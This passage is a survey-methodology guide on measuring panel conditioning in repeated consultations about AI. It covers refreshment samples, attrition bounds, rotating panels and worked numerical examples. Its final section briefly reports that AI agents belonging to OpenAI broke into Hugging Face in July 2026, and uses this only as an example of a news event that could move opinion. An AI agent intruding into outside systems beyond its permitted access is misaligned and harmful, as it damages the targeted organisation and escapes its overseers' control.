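People don't remember other surveys reliably, and the platform may have better information. Hillygus and Snell ask panel companies to share what kinds of surveys members have been invited to and completed, not just how many. They also recommend asking people at the end of the first round what they thought of the survey, which can help predict who won't come back.

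These records create a privacy risk. One identifier could link a person's views on abortion, religion and AI over several years, and someone who knew a few details about her might recognise her without a name. The institute should therefore keep control items few and broad. It should also store the list that connects identifiers to platform accounts apart from the answers, limit who can open it, and delete it on a date set in advance. Scrambling a platform's account numbers with a standard formula is not enough, because anyone with a list of those numbers could apply the same formula and match the results.

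The institute also has to tell participants that it will link their answers across rounds. Expecting another round may itself prompt reflection, so everyone in a randomised comparison should get the same notice.

### Work out how many people to invite

The table gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups for a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect a real gap of a given size four times out of five (80% power). The figures assume simple random samples in which about half of people agree with the statement.

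| Gap between the groups | People per group | Invitations per group if half respond |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 8 points | 610 | 1,220 |
| 10 points | 390 | 780 |

The number of people needed per group is roughly 3.92 divided by the square of the gap, where a five-point gap is 0.05. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number. Detecting a three-point effect, which would be ordinary in the studies of election and social panels, takes about 4,360 people per group.

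A round of 1,000 people split evenly between returning and fresh participants can reliably detect a gap of about nine points. If only 200 of the 1,000 are fresh, the smallest gap it can reliably detect rises to about 11 points, so a small refreshment sample may miss even the ten-point effect in the invented example. Combining three rounds, with 500 different people in each group every time, would lower the detectable gap to about five points if the effect stays the same. An organiser who tests many questions should also choose the most important ones in advance to limit chance findings.

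Weighting can greatly increase the sample sizes needed. If it reduced precision as much as Hadfield and Konya calculated for Global Dialogues, detecting a five-point gap would take about 8,300 people per group. If the institute assigns people to groups by lottery, it can test whether the questions affected the participants without using these weights. It needs them only to estimate the average effect across the world.

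Correcting for attrition also takes more people. If younger participants are less likely to return, the few who do must be given more weight, which makes the result less precise. Any estimate of how the returning group differs from those who left has a margin of error too. Some of the uncertainty doesn't shrink with sample size. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* cites a result by Das, Toepoel and van Soest that, for yes/no questions, the range of possible conditioning effects is as wide as the attrition rate if the organiser assumes nothing about who left. When 40% of participants leave, that range spans 40 points. She may do better to spend money on persuading people to stay than on recruiting more.

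### Common planning errors

Some ways of keeping participants can also condition them. Hillygus and Snell note that organisers often send people the results of earlier rounds to hold their interest, and suggest sending these results to a random part of the panel to test whether they have this effect. They also describe questionnaires that show people their previous answer and ask whether it still holds, a practice that may lead researchers to underestimate change. If a question has to be reworded, they recommend giving some participants the old version, so that the organiser can separate the effect of the new wording from a change of opinion.

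| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The organiser starts keeping identifiers only in the third round | Some supposedly fresh participants say they have taken part before |
| Fresh participants come from a different platform or answer weeks later | The groups also differ on control items, or on questions that neither has seen before |
| The wording changes for everyone at once | Fresh and returning participants' answers both jump in the same round |
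| Returning participants receive a report on earlier results | They differ from fresh participants most on the questions that the report covered |
| The questionnaire shows people their previous answers | Hardly anyone changes an answer on those questions, while other answers vary as usual |
| The filler questionnaire is too close to the subject | The two random groups give similar answers, but both differ from newcomers |
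| One group gets a longer or duller questionnaire | The groups return at different rates, or those who return differ in their entry answers |
| The refreshment sample is too small | The margin of error includes both no effect and an effect large enough to change the decision |

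## Estimating the effect from a refreshment sample

An organiser who has kept these records and recruited a refreshment sample can estimate the conditioning effect. Methods differ in how they estimate what the returning participants would have answered if nobody had consulted them before.

### Why the gap between the groups is not the effect

In January, 1,000 people answer the institute's questionnaire, and 52% favour a rule that AI systems should keep their moral opinions to themselves. In March, 600 of them return, and 66% of those 600 favour the rule. The institute also recruits 1,000 new participants in March, and 55% of them favour it.

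The 11-point gap in March doesn't measure only the effect of having answered before, because the people who came back already liked the rule more in January, when everyone was new. The institute has their January answers, and 56% of the 600 who returned were in favour then, compared with 46% of the 400 who later dropped out.

Let *u* be the percentage of the 600 who would have been in favour in March if the institute had never consulted them. Whatever *u* is, the gap splits into two parts:

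*66 − 55 = (66 − u) + (u − 55)*

The first bracket is the conditioning effect, and the second is the selection difference, which comes from who chose to return. The whole gap is conditioning if *u* is 55 and selection if *u* is 66. The institute can't determine *u* from the March answers alone, however many people it recruits.

### Correcting with the answers given at entry

One way to fill in *u* is to assume that the returning participants' lead would have stayed the same. They were four points ahead of the full January sample at entry, so without the consultation they would have been four points ahead of the fresh participants in March, at 59%. The rise of 14 points from the January sample (52%) to the returning participants (66%) then breaks down as follows:

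| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Selection difference | 56 − 52 | 4 |
| True change | 55 − 52 | 3 |
| Conditioning effect | 66 − (55 + 4) | 7 |

Following the 600 people over time gives the same answer. Their support rose by ten points, three of which match the rise in the population, leaving seven.

*Can I Use a Panel?* (Das, Toepoel and van Soest, 2007) sets out this correction for yes/no questions. *A Test Based on Panel Refreshments for Panel Conditioning* (Van Landeghem, 2014) adapts the method to check whether trends in "stated utility", roughly how well off people say they feel, were real. The method needs no further rounds, but it works only if the institute asked the same question in the same way in January.

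The seven-point estimate assumes that the four-point lead observed at entry would have lasted until March, but the lead could have grown or shrunk. People who return may be more interested in AI and follow the news about it more closely. Without any consultation, they might have moved from 56% to 61%, while those who left stayed at 46%. The population would still be at 55%, as the refreshment sample indicates, but the conditioning effect would be five points instead of seven.

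The lead could also have faded. As the kidney studies found, people who are torn may answer differently from one day to the next. Some participants may have happened to favour the rule in January, enjoyed the survey more that day, and come back for that reason. The January figure for returning participants would then include some support that wouldn't have lasted. If half of the lead had gone by March, *u* would be 57% and the conditioning effect would be nine points.

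### Matching on survival

Survey researchers say that people who stay in a panel "survive", which gives the next method its name. The institute compares the 600 with only the fresh participants who also come back next time, rather than with the whole refreshment sample. It has to wait until May to find out who they are. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 fresh participants return in May, and 58% of those 600 returners were in favour when they first answered in March. The estimated conditioning effect is then 66 − 58, or eight points.

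Using the 58% in place of *u* assumes that the people who come back after their first round would hold the same views on average in March, whether they joined in January or March. If the returning participants had completed three earlier rounds, the institute would compare them with fresh participants who complete three more rounds.

Halpern-Manners used this method in the General Social Survey, and several other researchers have used it because they believed it removes the effect of attrition. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, by Shoki Okubo, a sociologist at Toyo University, shows that it may not. After the January round, the returning participants decided to come back. The fresh ones made that decision after the March round, the round the institute is comparing. If a passing mood in March affects both a person's answer and her willingness to return, it affects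 who is in the matched fresh group but not who is in the returning group.

Waiting longer deals with this problem if people decide the same way after every round whether to return. The institute compares January entrants who answered in January, March and May with March entrants who answered in March, May and July. Everyone compared has twice chosen to return, once right after the March round. Okubo calls this symmetric matching. It measures the effect on people who stay for three rounds, which may differ from the effect on everyone who came back once.

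### What it means when the methods agree

The estimates of seven and eight points differ because the two groups of returning participants had different leads over their own samples at entry. People who returned after January had been four points ahead (56% against 52%), and people who returned after March had been three points ahead (58% against 55%). The difference between the two methods' estimates always equals the difference between these leads, because the returning participants' answers in March cancel out.

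Agreement between the methods is therefore evidence that the people who returned differed from the rest by about the same amount both times, but it doesn't separately confirm that asking people changed their answers. In this example, the one-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

A large disagreement would show that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. If the institute had raised its payment in March, less enthusiastic people might have come back in May. They would be a poor match for January's returning participants, so the entry correction would be the better estimate. But if a scandal in February had led people interested in AI to favour the rule, the lead at entry would be out of date. The matched fresh group would show the current lead, so survival matching would be better.

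The two methods can also give the same wrong estimate. If moods affect who returns, the entry correction picks up temporary support from January, and survival matching picks it up from March. In the earlier case where half of the lead faded, both estimates would be too low.

Okubo tested this with simulated samples of 4,800 people who had joined earlier and 960 fresh participants, about the size of a real Japanese panel. When a person's temporary state affected whether they returned, the entry correction's 95% interval contained the true effect in only 36% of runs, and survival matching's did in 53%. A test for disagreement between the two methods found a problem in 4% of runs, about the rate expected by chance. Comparing survival matching with symmetric matching detected the problem in 99% of runs. An institute that can follow both groups for long enough should make that comparison as well.

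### Limits without any assumption about who leaves

The institute can also calculate the highest and lowest possible values of *u* instead of guessing it. Suppose a population of 1,000 people, of whom 600 would return after a first round and 400 would not. The refreshment sample suggests that 550 of the 1,000 would favour the rule in March if nobody had consulted them.

All 550 supporters could be among the 600 who return, which would put *u* at 550 out of 600, or 91.7%. At the other extreme, all 400 who leave could be in favour, which would leave 150 supporters among the 600 and put *u* at 25%. Support among the returning participants is actually 66%, so the effect of having consulted them lies between 66 − 91.7 = −25.7 points and 66 − 25 = +41.0 points.

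In general, if *p* is the share who return, *r* is support among returning participants, and *f* is support among fresh ones, the limits are:

*lowest effect = r − min(1, f / p)*

*highest effect = r − max(0, (f − 1 + p) / p)*

These limits are too wide to be of much use here, since they don't settle whether consulting people made them like the rule more or less. The January answers don't narrow them, because someone who favoured the rule in January could have turned against it by March for reasons unrelated to the consultation. If 90% of people had returned and the percentages were the same, the limits on the effect would narrow to +4.9 and +16.0 points. Once retention passes about 83%, the lower limit is above zero, so attrition alone can't explain the gap.

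The main limits in the journal version of Das and colleagues' paper, *Nonparametric Tests of Panel Conditioning and Attrition Bias in Panel Surveys* (2011), are for a different effect: how much a first consultation would change the March answers of the whole population, including people who wouldn't come back. This effect depends on how the 400 people who left would have answered if they had returned, which is unknown. Of the 600 who did return, 396 are in favour. Support after consultation would therefore be 39.6% if none of the other 400 were in favour and 79.6% if all of them were. Without any consultation, 55% would be in favour, so the effect on the population lies between −15.4 and +24.6 points.

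This range is 40 points wide, compared with 66.7 for returning participants. It is narrower because the 600 observed answers count directly towards the population's average, and only 400 are missing. An organiser who wants to correct a published round needs the effect on returning participants, since they are the people in it. The effect on the population matters to someone asking what would happen if everyone were consulted, for example in a campaign of public deliberation.

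### Results from a Dutch internet panel

Das and colleagues applied their methods to the CentERpanel, whose members represent the Dutch population and fill in an online questionnaire every week. They compared people answering a set of questions for the second time with a refreshment sample answering it for the first time. The table shows five of the questions, with limits and estimates for returning participants in percentage points. The estimates use the entry correction.

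| Question | Share who left | Gap between returning and fresh | Limits without assumptions | Estimate and margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what campylobacter is | 18.8% | 6.2 | 1.1 to 24.3 | 5.9 ± 3.6 |
| Knows what cross-infection is | 18.8% | 6.7 | −7.9 to 15.2 | 5.9 ± 4.1 |
| Has heard of a pension information foundation | 10.7% | 5.2 | 3.9 to 15.9 | 5.2 ± 3.0 |
| Is positive about Turkey joining the EU | 2.4% | 1.8 | 0.2 to 2.7 | 1.8 ± 4.4 |
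| Is satisfied with their (future) pension | 9.3% | −2.2 | −5.5 to 4.8 | −2.6 ± 5.2 |

Only the three knowledge questions in the table showed a significant effect. A fourth, on salmonella, did not, but 97% of people said they knew what it was when first asked, so there was little room for a rise. Das and colleagues found no significant effect on attitudes, behaviour or expectations. The limits are also estimates with sampling error. For campylobacter, the lower limit of 1.1 points was not significantly above zero. The pension foundation question was the only one for which the evidence for conditioning held without any assumption about who had left.

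Das and colleagues suggest that the first survey prompted some people to learn more. The result for the foundation has a more direct explanation. The question named the organisation and asked whether people had ever heard of it, so anyone who remembered the first questionnaire could truthfully say yes the second time. For the other two, people reported whether they knew what a term meant, and some may have said yes because the word looked familiar.

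The results for attitudes are less reassuring than they appear, because with margins of four to five points the study would usually have missed an effect of two or three points. It would probably have detected one as large as the seven points in the worked example. The estimates depended little on the choice of assumption. For campylobacter, they ranged only from 5.9 to 6.2 points, because the people who left had given almost the same answers as those who stayed.

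### Opposite assumptions about the same data

Researchers who study attrition also use refreshment samples, but they generally assume that earlier interviews don't change people's answers. The best-known method comes from *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2001). The paper showed that a refreshment sample can reveal attrition that ordinary corrections miss, where a person's chance of leaving the panel depends on the answer they would have given later.

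In the example, this approach assumes that 66% of the 600 would have been in favour even without the consultation. For support in the whole population to be 55%, only 38.5% of the 400 who left can now be in favour. Since 46% of them were in favour in January, their support must have fallen by 7.5 points while support among the 600 rose by ten. Under the entry correction, 59% of the 600 would instead have been in favour without the consultation and 49% of the 400 are in favour now, a rise of three points in each group.

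| Approach | Support among the 600 if never consulted | Conditioning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the whole gap as conditioning | 55% | 11 |
| Match on survival | 58% | 8 |
| Correct with entry answers | 59% | 7 |
| Treat the whole gap as attrition | 66% | 0 |
| Assume nothing about attrition | 25% to 91.7% | −25.7 to +41.0 |

Every row fits the January and March figures. The attrition explanation seems less likely here, because the views of people who stayed and people who left would have had to move sharply in opposite directions within two months. But that is a judgement about plausibility, and attrition would be a more believable explanation if a scandal had divided enthusiasts from everyone else.

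Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) explain the attrition method in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*. For a yes/no question, there are eight combinations of January answer, March answer and whether the person returned. The panel shows the size of the four groups who returned. For those who left, the institute knows how many there are, how many were in favour in January and, if being asked in January doesn't change people's March answers, how many are in favour in March. It doesn't know how many of them were in favour both times. The method fills this gap by assuming that a person's January and March views each affect the odds of returning, but that neither view changes the other's effect.

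In 500 simulated data sets, each with 10,000 original and 5,000 fresh participants, the method estimated the true values accurately. A common alternative, which assumes that leaving depends only on answers the organiser has already seen, did much worse. When Deng and colleagues simulated people whose January and March views reinforced each other, the results were biased. None of the simulated people changed their answers because of an earlier interview, so the tests show that the method handles attrition well when there is no conditioning.

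Hoonhout and Ridder (2019), in *Nonignorable Attrition in Multi-Period Panels With Refreshment Samples*, describe the method as "just-identified" in a two-round panel, meaning that two rounds and a refreshment sample contain exactly enough information to fit it, with none left to estimate a conditioning effect. Because of the same shortage, methods for studying conditioning can estimate the effect only by making restrictive assumptions about attrition, for example that the lead at entry stays constant.

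### Okubo's result of October 2026

Okubo asks what a refreshment sample can establish when an organiser allows for both problems at once. His main result applies to answers on a continuous scale. It assumes that having answered before changes people's scores but not their order, so someone who would have scored higher than another person without an earlier round still does after one.

The method tests one possible effect at a time. Suppose the institute measures support for the rule on a scale from 0 to 100 and wants to know whether earlier participation could have raised everyone's score by five points. It subtracts five from each returning participant's score, then checks whether the resulting group could be part of the population that the refreshment sample represents. If 50 people in every 1,000 would score above 90 without being consulted, the 600 who return can't include 60 such people,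 so an effect that implies they do is impossible. If the group fits at every point of the scale, the effect combined with some pattern of attrition would fully explain the data, and the effect remains possible.

If the institute doesn't restrict how far different scores may move, the average effect on returning participants could lie anywhere within a wide range. For answers that follow a bell curve, that range is 0.70 standard deviations wide when 80% of people return and 1.29 wide when 60% do. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, this is about 17 and 32 points. Okubo notes that the limits on the average hold even if earlier participation changes the order of people's scores.

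The range can be much narrower if everyone's score moves by the same amount. In one set of simulations with 80% retention, it was at most 0.26 standard deviations wide. But ruling out small shifts can depend on people with extremely high or low scores, and a sample may contain none.

Okubo also proves that a longer history doesn't narrow the range of possible effects unless the institute assumes some connection between who stays in different rounds. This is true even with ten rounds of answers from the same people, a full record of when they left and a long list of entry questions. The constant lead assumed in the entry correction is one such connection.

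When a question offers only a few answers, as most in an AI consultation do, Okubo's main result reduces to a check on whether attrition alone could explain the data. It could if, for every answer, the share among returning participants multiplied by the retention rate is no higher than the share in the refreshment sample. In the example, the products are 0.6 × 66% = 39.6% and 0.6 × 34% = 20.4%, which are below the refreshment sample's 55% and 45%, so attrition alone could explain the figures. At 90% retention, the first product would be 59.4%, which exceeds 55%, and attrition alone could not explain them. Before concluding that conditioning was responsible, the institute would still have to allow for sampling error and check that the refreshment sample was comparable.

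### Sampling error

The seven-point estimate combines four percentages, three of which come from the same 1,000 people. The analyst can calculate its margin of error by resampling whole people. She draws 1,000 people at random from the January sample, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She keeps each person's answers together with the record of whether they returned. She then resamples the refreshment sample in the same way, recalculates the estimate, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the estimates gives the 95% confidence interval.

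If 120 of the 600 returning participants changed their answer between January and March, the margin would be about 4.8 points, and the range would be roughly 2 to 12 points. With only 200 fresh participants, the margin would be about 7.8 points, and the range would include zero. Survival matching has a margin of about 5.5 points, partly because it uses only the fresh participants who return.

Resampling answers instead of people can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Okubo combined 23 facts about childhood from the Japanese panel into one comparison between groups. Treating the 23 facts as independent gave a standard error of 0.0095 standard deviations. Resampling people gave 0.0186, about twice as large, because the same participants had answered all 23 questions.

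Resampling does not account for uncertainty about *u*, so the institute should also publish the estimate for other plausible leads. If the returning participants' lead in March without consultation could have been anything from zero to eight points, the conditioning effect would range from 11 points down to three, even before sampling error.

### Weighting and control items

Weighting can remove differences that the institute has measured, such as age. Deng and colleagues warn that adjusting for demographic characteristics alone is unlikely to correct for attrition. In Okubo's simulations, weighting people by their estimated chance of staying gave biased results whenever an unmeasured trait affected who left.

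An organiser who combines weighting with the entry correction has to use the same weights throughout. Suppose that weighting the 600 to match the January sample's age mix lowers their support from 56% to 54% in January and from 66% to 64% in March. Their lead at entry is then two points, so the estimate is 64 − (55 + 2), which is still seven points. If the organiser used the weighted March figure but subtracted the unweighted four-point lead, they would remove the age difference twice and get five points.

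Control items offer another way to estimate the selection difference. Suppose the share of people who grew up in a religious household is 3 percentage points higher among returning participants than among fresh ones. Answering questions about AI can't have changed their upbringing. If selection affected opinions about the rule just as much, the institute would subtract 3 points from the 11-point gap and get a conditioning effect of 8 points. If selection affected opinions twice as much, the conditioning effect would be 5 points, and if half as much, 9.5.

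The data don't measure that ratio directly, so the organiser has to justify it or report a range. Okubo warns that a small gap on the control items isn't enough to show that selection has little effect on the opinion in question. People's upbringing may be only weakly related to whether they stay in a panel on AI. Answers about upbringing can also be less fixed than they seem. Of the 23 Japanese items, only the one on whether the childhood home had a telephone showed a significant difference between two entry groups. Okubo suggests that phones may have become more common while the participants were growing up, or that the wording of the question had changed.

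### When the refreshment sample is not comparable

Some supposedly fresh participants may have taken part before under another account. If they made up a tenth of the refreshment sample and answered like the other returning participants, the sample would show 56.1% support instead of 55%. The institute would then overestimate the true change by about one point and underestimate the conditioning effect by the same amount.

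Recruiting the refreshment sample from another platform can cause a larger error. Suppose people on the new platform are three points less likely to favour the rule, so the sample shows 52% instead of 55%. The institute would conclude that opinion had not changed since January. Its entry correction would give a conditioning effect of ten points instead of seven, and survival matching would give 11 instead of eight. The estimates would still be only one point apart, so comparing the methods would not reveal the error. Control items might reveal it, but only if the two platforms' members also differ on those items.

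A change in how answers are collected can cause the same problem. In the Japanese panel, interviewers collect questionnaires from people who joined in 2007, while those who joined in 2011 return theirs by post. Okubo points out that if this difference shifts every answer by a constant amount, no adjustment within either group can remove the shift.

If the institute has to change platforms, it should recruit fresh participants from both platforms in the same round and give them the same questionnaire. In this example, it would find 55% support on the old platform and 52% on the new. It could then use the old platform's figure to estimate conditioning, and avoid treating the three-point difference as a difference in public opinion.

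## Reading a rotating panel over many rounds

A single refreshment sample lets the institute estimate the conditioning effect in one round. In a rotating panel, new people join regularly, so the organiser can compare newer and longer-serving members in every round. Such a panel can give the right trend even if nobody knows how large the effect is, but only under conditions that real panels often don't meet.

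### Unemployment and time in panel

The Current Population Survey produces the official US unemployment rate each month. It interviews each household for four consecutive months, pauses for eight, and then interviews it for four more. A new group of households enters every month, so in any month about an eighth of the households are giving their first interview, an eighth their second, and so on. Each of the eight groups is meant to represent the country, so their unemployment rates should differ only by chance.

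Survey estimates differ systematically depending on how many times respondents have been interviewed. Barbara Bailar documented this in 1975, and statisticians call it rotation group bias or time-in-panel bias. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (Okubo, September 2026) analyses figures McIllece published for 2003 to 2022. These figures imply that the number of people counted as unemployed is about 11% lower at the fourth interview than at the first, and about 16% lower at the eighth. If the first interviews gave an unemployment rate of 5%, the last would give about 4.2%.

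Time-in-panel bias includes selection as well as conditioning, because different people answer at different interviews. In *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*, Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017) found that the bias in the unemployment rate had worsened over time and jumped after the survey was redesigned in 1994. According to *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, Krueger and colleagues' adjustment for non-response accounted for more than a third of the increase in the bias after 1993. Krueger and colleagues cautioned that observational evidence couldn't settle the cause.

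Among people who answered all eight times, the unemployment rate fell by about 1.2 points per interview, on an index where 100 is the average of the eight groups, or about 8.5% between the first interview and the last. This decline was the same before and after the redesign, while the overall bias grew, so the growth probably came from people who missed some interviews.

The remaining slope may come from selection rather than conditioning. Williams and Mallows showed in 1970 that selection can produce a slope even among people who answer every time. Suppose 6% of people are unemployed in each of two months, with half of the first month's unemployed finding work by the second and an equal number of other people losing it. If 90% of unemployed people and 80% of everyone else answer the first interview, and 80% of both groups answer the second, unemployment among those who answer both falls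 from 6.7% to 6.3%, even though the survey hasn't changed anyone's answers.

Differences in the questionnaire can also cause the bias. In 1968 and 1969, interviewers asked people outside the labour force extra questions at the first and fifth interviews only. The count of unemployed people was about 15% lower at the second interview than at the first, and it rose again at the fifth. In 1970, the extra questions were moved to the fourth and eighth interviews, and in later averages the count rose at those two instead. The same bias could arise in an AI consultation if newcomers were given a set of entry questions just before the main set.

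Repeated rounds can change how people answer without shifting the average. *Rotation Group Bias in Reporting of Household Purchases* (Bach and Eckman, 2020) found that people in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey became more likely to report what they had spent, and less likely to round the amount, as they completed more rounds. The number of purchases and the average amount spent did not change.

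### Why a steady bias can leave the trend intact

Suppose the institute keeps each entry group for three rounds, and each round has equal numbers of first-time, second-time and third-time participants. Earlier participation raises agreement with the institute's statement by four points among second-timers and six points among third-timers. The bias in the overall result is then (0 + 4 + 6) / 3, or 3.3 points, in every round. If true agreement is 50% in one round and 53% in the next, the institute records 53.3% and 56.3%, which overstates both levels but gives the correct three-point change.

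This works only for the overall result. If the institute instead followed the people who took part in both rounds, half of them would be moving from their first round to their second and half from their second to their third. Their agreement would rise by an average of three points from one round to the next, even if public opinion never changed.

The relative sizes of the entry groups also have to stay the same. If the groups shrink from 400 people to 300 and then 200 as participants drop out, the bias is 2.7 points instead of 3.3. A better reminder system that kept all 400 people in each group would then raise the result by 0.7 points. The organiser can prevent this by weighting each entry group to a third of the total, although that doesn't correct for differences between the people who left and those who stayed.

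This kind of weighting doesn't help if the conditioning effect changes. Suppose AI agents become a common topic of conversation, and people who have answered the question think about it more between rounds. If the effects grow from 0, 4 and 6 points to 0, 7 and 9, the bias rises to 5.3 points and the institute reports a two-point increase that didn't happen. The growing bias in the US unemployment figures shows that even a carefully balanced rotation can't guarantee a stable bias.

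A balanced total also doesn't show the size of the effect. Published figures of 53.3% and 56.3% could come from a public that stands at 50% and 53% with conditioning, or at 53.3% and 56.3% without it. To investigate, the organiser needs the results for each entry group in each round.

### While the panel fills up

A new rotating panel can't have a constant mix at first, because nobody has taken part before. With the same effects and equal groups, the results for a public that stays at 50% would be:

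| Round | Participants | Bias | Recorded agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All first-time | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | Half first-time, half second-time | 2 | 52% |
| 3 and later | A third each of first-, second- and third-time | 3.3 | 53.3% |

This looks like an opinion trend levelling off. The simplest remedy is to start the published trend at the third round. An institute that consults people every two months would have to wait four months, or ten if each group stayed for six rounds. Until then, it could compare only the first-time participants in each round, but with about 330 of them per round, the margin of error on a change would be about 7.6 points.

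Missing a single recruitment upsets the mix again. Suppose the budget runs short and no new group joins in round 10. Everyone in that round is there for the second or third time, so the bias rises to five points. It then falls to three in round 11, when the panel has no second-time members, and to two in round 12, when it has no third-time members, before returning to 3.3. A reader who didn't know about the missed recruitment might attribute the rise and fall to events in the news.

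### Two readings of the same scores

With results for each entry group, an organiser might expect to be able to work out the conditioning effect. Suppose the percentages who agree are:

| Entry group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 54 | 58 |
| Two | – | 50 | 54 |
| Three | – | – | 50 |

Every group starts at 50, and agreement rises only after people join. The obvious explanation is that each extra round in the panel raises agreement by four points and public opinion hasn't moved.

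But suppose taking part has no effect, and public agreement is rising by four points per round. Group one follows the public from 50 to 54 to 58. Group two happens to be four points less likely to agree than group one, so it starts at 50 in round 2 and reaches 54 in round 3. Group three is another four points lower, so it starts at 50 in round 3. These assumptions produce the same table.

There are endless other combinations, including some in which the public moves the opposite way:

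| True change per round | Conditioning per extra round | Each entry group compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 0 |
| +4 | 0 | −4 |
| +2 | +2 | −2 |
| −6 | +10 | +6 |

Okubo proves that this problem affects every panel of this kind, however many people take part and however many rounds it runs. He assumes that a group's average is the sum of separate effects for the round, the entry group and time in panel. Since the round and the date someone joined determine how long they have been in the panel, a steady trend in one effect can always be explained equally well by trends in the other two. Demographers have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, year and year of birth.

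If each entry group is a fair sample of the same population, the three first-time results of 50% mean that the public hasn't moved, which rules out the second explanation. A small drift in recruitment is more plausible than a decline of exactly four points every time, for instance if the people on a platform who care most about AI sign up first. If the organiser is confident that successive groups differ by no more than one point, the effect is between three and five points the second time people take part, and between six and ten the third.

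The uncertainty grows with each round people stay. Okubo simulated a 19-round panel with 500 people per entry group in every round. Even with the correct limit on how much the groups could drift, the typical interval for the effect at the seventeenth round was 0.9 standard deviations wide.

Another common assumption, that conditioning stops growing after the first few rounds, leads to the opposite conclusion here. If the effect is the same in people's second and third rounds, group one's rise from 54 to 58 between rounds 2 and 3 must be a true change. Public opinion is then moving by four points per round, and the conditioning effect is zero. An organiser who assumes comparable recruitment and one who assumes an early plateau would report opposite findings from the same nine-cell table, and neither could use its scores to show which assumption is right. Randomised question exposure could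 resolve the disagreement because it doesn't depend on comparing entry groups.

The scores do show whether the effect speeds up or slows down. Suppose the effects are 0, 4 and 6 points, so group one scores 50, 54 and 56 in rounds 1 to 3, while group two still scores 50 and 54 in rounds 2 and 3. Between rounds 2 and 3, group one rises by two points and group two by four. Both groups lived through the same events, and a fixed difference between them can't explain why one rose more. Under Okubo's assumptions, time in panel must have mattered, although effects of 0, 0 and −2 would fit the scores as well as 0, 4 and 6. If every group instead rose by the same amount each round, the scores would be compatible with no conditioning.

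### Recruiting less often than every round

To save money, the institute might recruit only in odd-numbered rounds and keep each group for four rounds. Once the panel is full, everyone in an odd round is taking part for the first or third time, and everyone in an even round for the second or fourth. If conditioning shifts people's answers by 0, 4, 6 and 6 points in their first, second, third and fourth rounds, the bias is three points in odd rounds and five in even rounds, so the published result goes up and down by two points even when public opinion stays the same.

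The organiser couldn't prove that conditioning was responsible. People in their second round never answer alongside newcomers, so the scores would be the same if public opinion itself rose in every even round and fell back afterwards. Comparable recruitment would let the organiser estimate the effect in people's third round by comparing them with newcomers, but not in their second or fourth.

Recruiting every two rounds leaves two patterns undetermined, the steady trend from the previous example and this alternating one. Recruiting every four rounds leaves four patterns undetermined. The Japanese panel that Okubo uses as an illustration recruited in rounds 1, 5 and 13, so the gaps between recruitments are all multiples of four. Without further assumptions, he could estimate the conditioning effect only for people in their 5th, 9th, 13th or 17th round, even if the groups were perfectly comparable.

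Irregular gaps between recruitment rounds can help if people stay long enough. Suppose the institute recruits in rounds 1, 3 and 6, and everyone stays through round 7. In round 6, newcomers answer alongside people in their fourth and sixth rounds, which breaks the alternating pattern and leaves only the steady trend undetermined. But if groups join in rounds 1, 4 and 8 and the panel ends after round 8, three patterns remain undetermined because the last group has answered only once. Running the panel for two more rounds would reduce that to one.

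Irregular recruitment changes the mix of first-time and returning participants, and so changes the bias in the overall result. Recruiting a group of the same size every round keeps the mix constant and leaves only the steady trend unresolved. This is the better choice if the institute can afford it.

### Giving participants a rest

The organiser can also vary the gaps between one person's rounds. Suppose each group takes part for two rounds, rests for two, and then takes part for two more, so group one answers in rounds 1, 2, 5 and 6. If taking part adds four points each time and public opinion stays the same, the group's scores are 50, 54, 58 and 62. If public opinion rises by four points per round and taking part has no effect, they are 50, 54, 66 and 70. With at least four groups starting in consecutive rounds, the organiser can use Okubo's method to distinguish these two explanations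 even if recruitment drifts, which isn't possible with equal gaps.

However, conditioning might grow with time rather than with the number of rounds. Someone who starts thinking about chatbots after her first questionnaire may keep thinking about them during the rest period. If her agreement rises by the same amount every month, the organiser still can't separate that rise from a steady change in public opinion.

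The eight-month break in the Current Population Survey has the same advantage, but researchers need at least ten consecutive monthly entry groups to use it. They also need each group's results month by month, because published averages mix real differences between the groups with the effects of repeated interviews. In McIllece's figures, the count of unemployed people falls by a smaller amount with each interview in a run of four, hardly changes over the break, and then falls again. As a description, this pattern fits neither a constant effect per interview nor a constant effect per month.

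### What control items can repair

In the table of scores that start at 50, the second explanation works only if each new group is four points less favourable than the one before. If recruitment had changed that much, the groups might also differ on control items such as religious upbringing.

Suppose the share with a religious upbringing falls by one point with each new group. As with a single refreshment sample, the result depends on the assumed ratio. If recruitment shifts agreement twice as much as it shifts the upbringing share, public opinion moves by two points per round and conditioning adds two points per extra round. If recruitment shifts both equally, public opinion moves by one point per round and conditioning adds three per extra round. Okubo suggests that an organiser who can't defend a range of ratios should use the items only to check whether the groups are comparable.

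Control items can't fix the problem caused by recruiting every other round. They give information about differences between entry groups, but those groups may be identical while everyone's answers rise in even rounds. The organiser would need another assumption, such as an early plateau, or evidence from outside the panel.

Okubo's proof assumes that every entry group answers in full whenever it is due to take part, so the institute has to correct separately for people who leave the panel, using the methods for a refreshment sample.

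### Before and after an event

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the attack in a technical report the following month. News like this could easily cause a real change in what people want from AI systems. Suppose the institute holds rounds at the start of March, May, July and September, and asks whether an AI agent should always get permission before connecting to an outside system. Suppose also that public agreement is 50% in the first three rounds and that the intrusion raises it to 55% by September.

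If the institute followed one group that joined in March, with conditioning effects of 0, 4, 6 and 6 points, it would record 50%, 54%, 56% and 61%. Agreement would appear to rise by an average of three points per round before the attack. An analyst who expected that trend to continue might attribute only two of the final five points to the attack. In a rotating panel that was already full by March, agreement would be 53.3% in each of the first three rounds and 58.3% in September, which gives the correct five-point rise.

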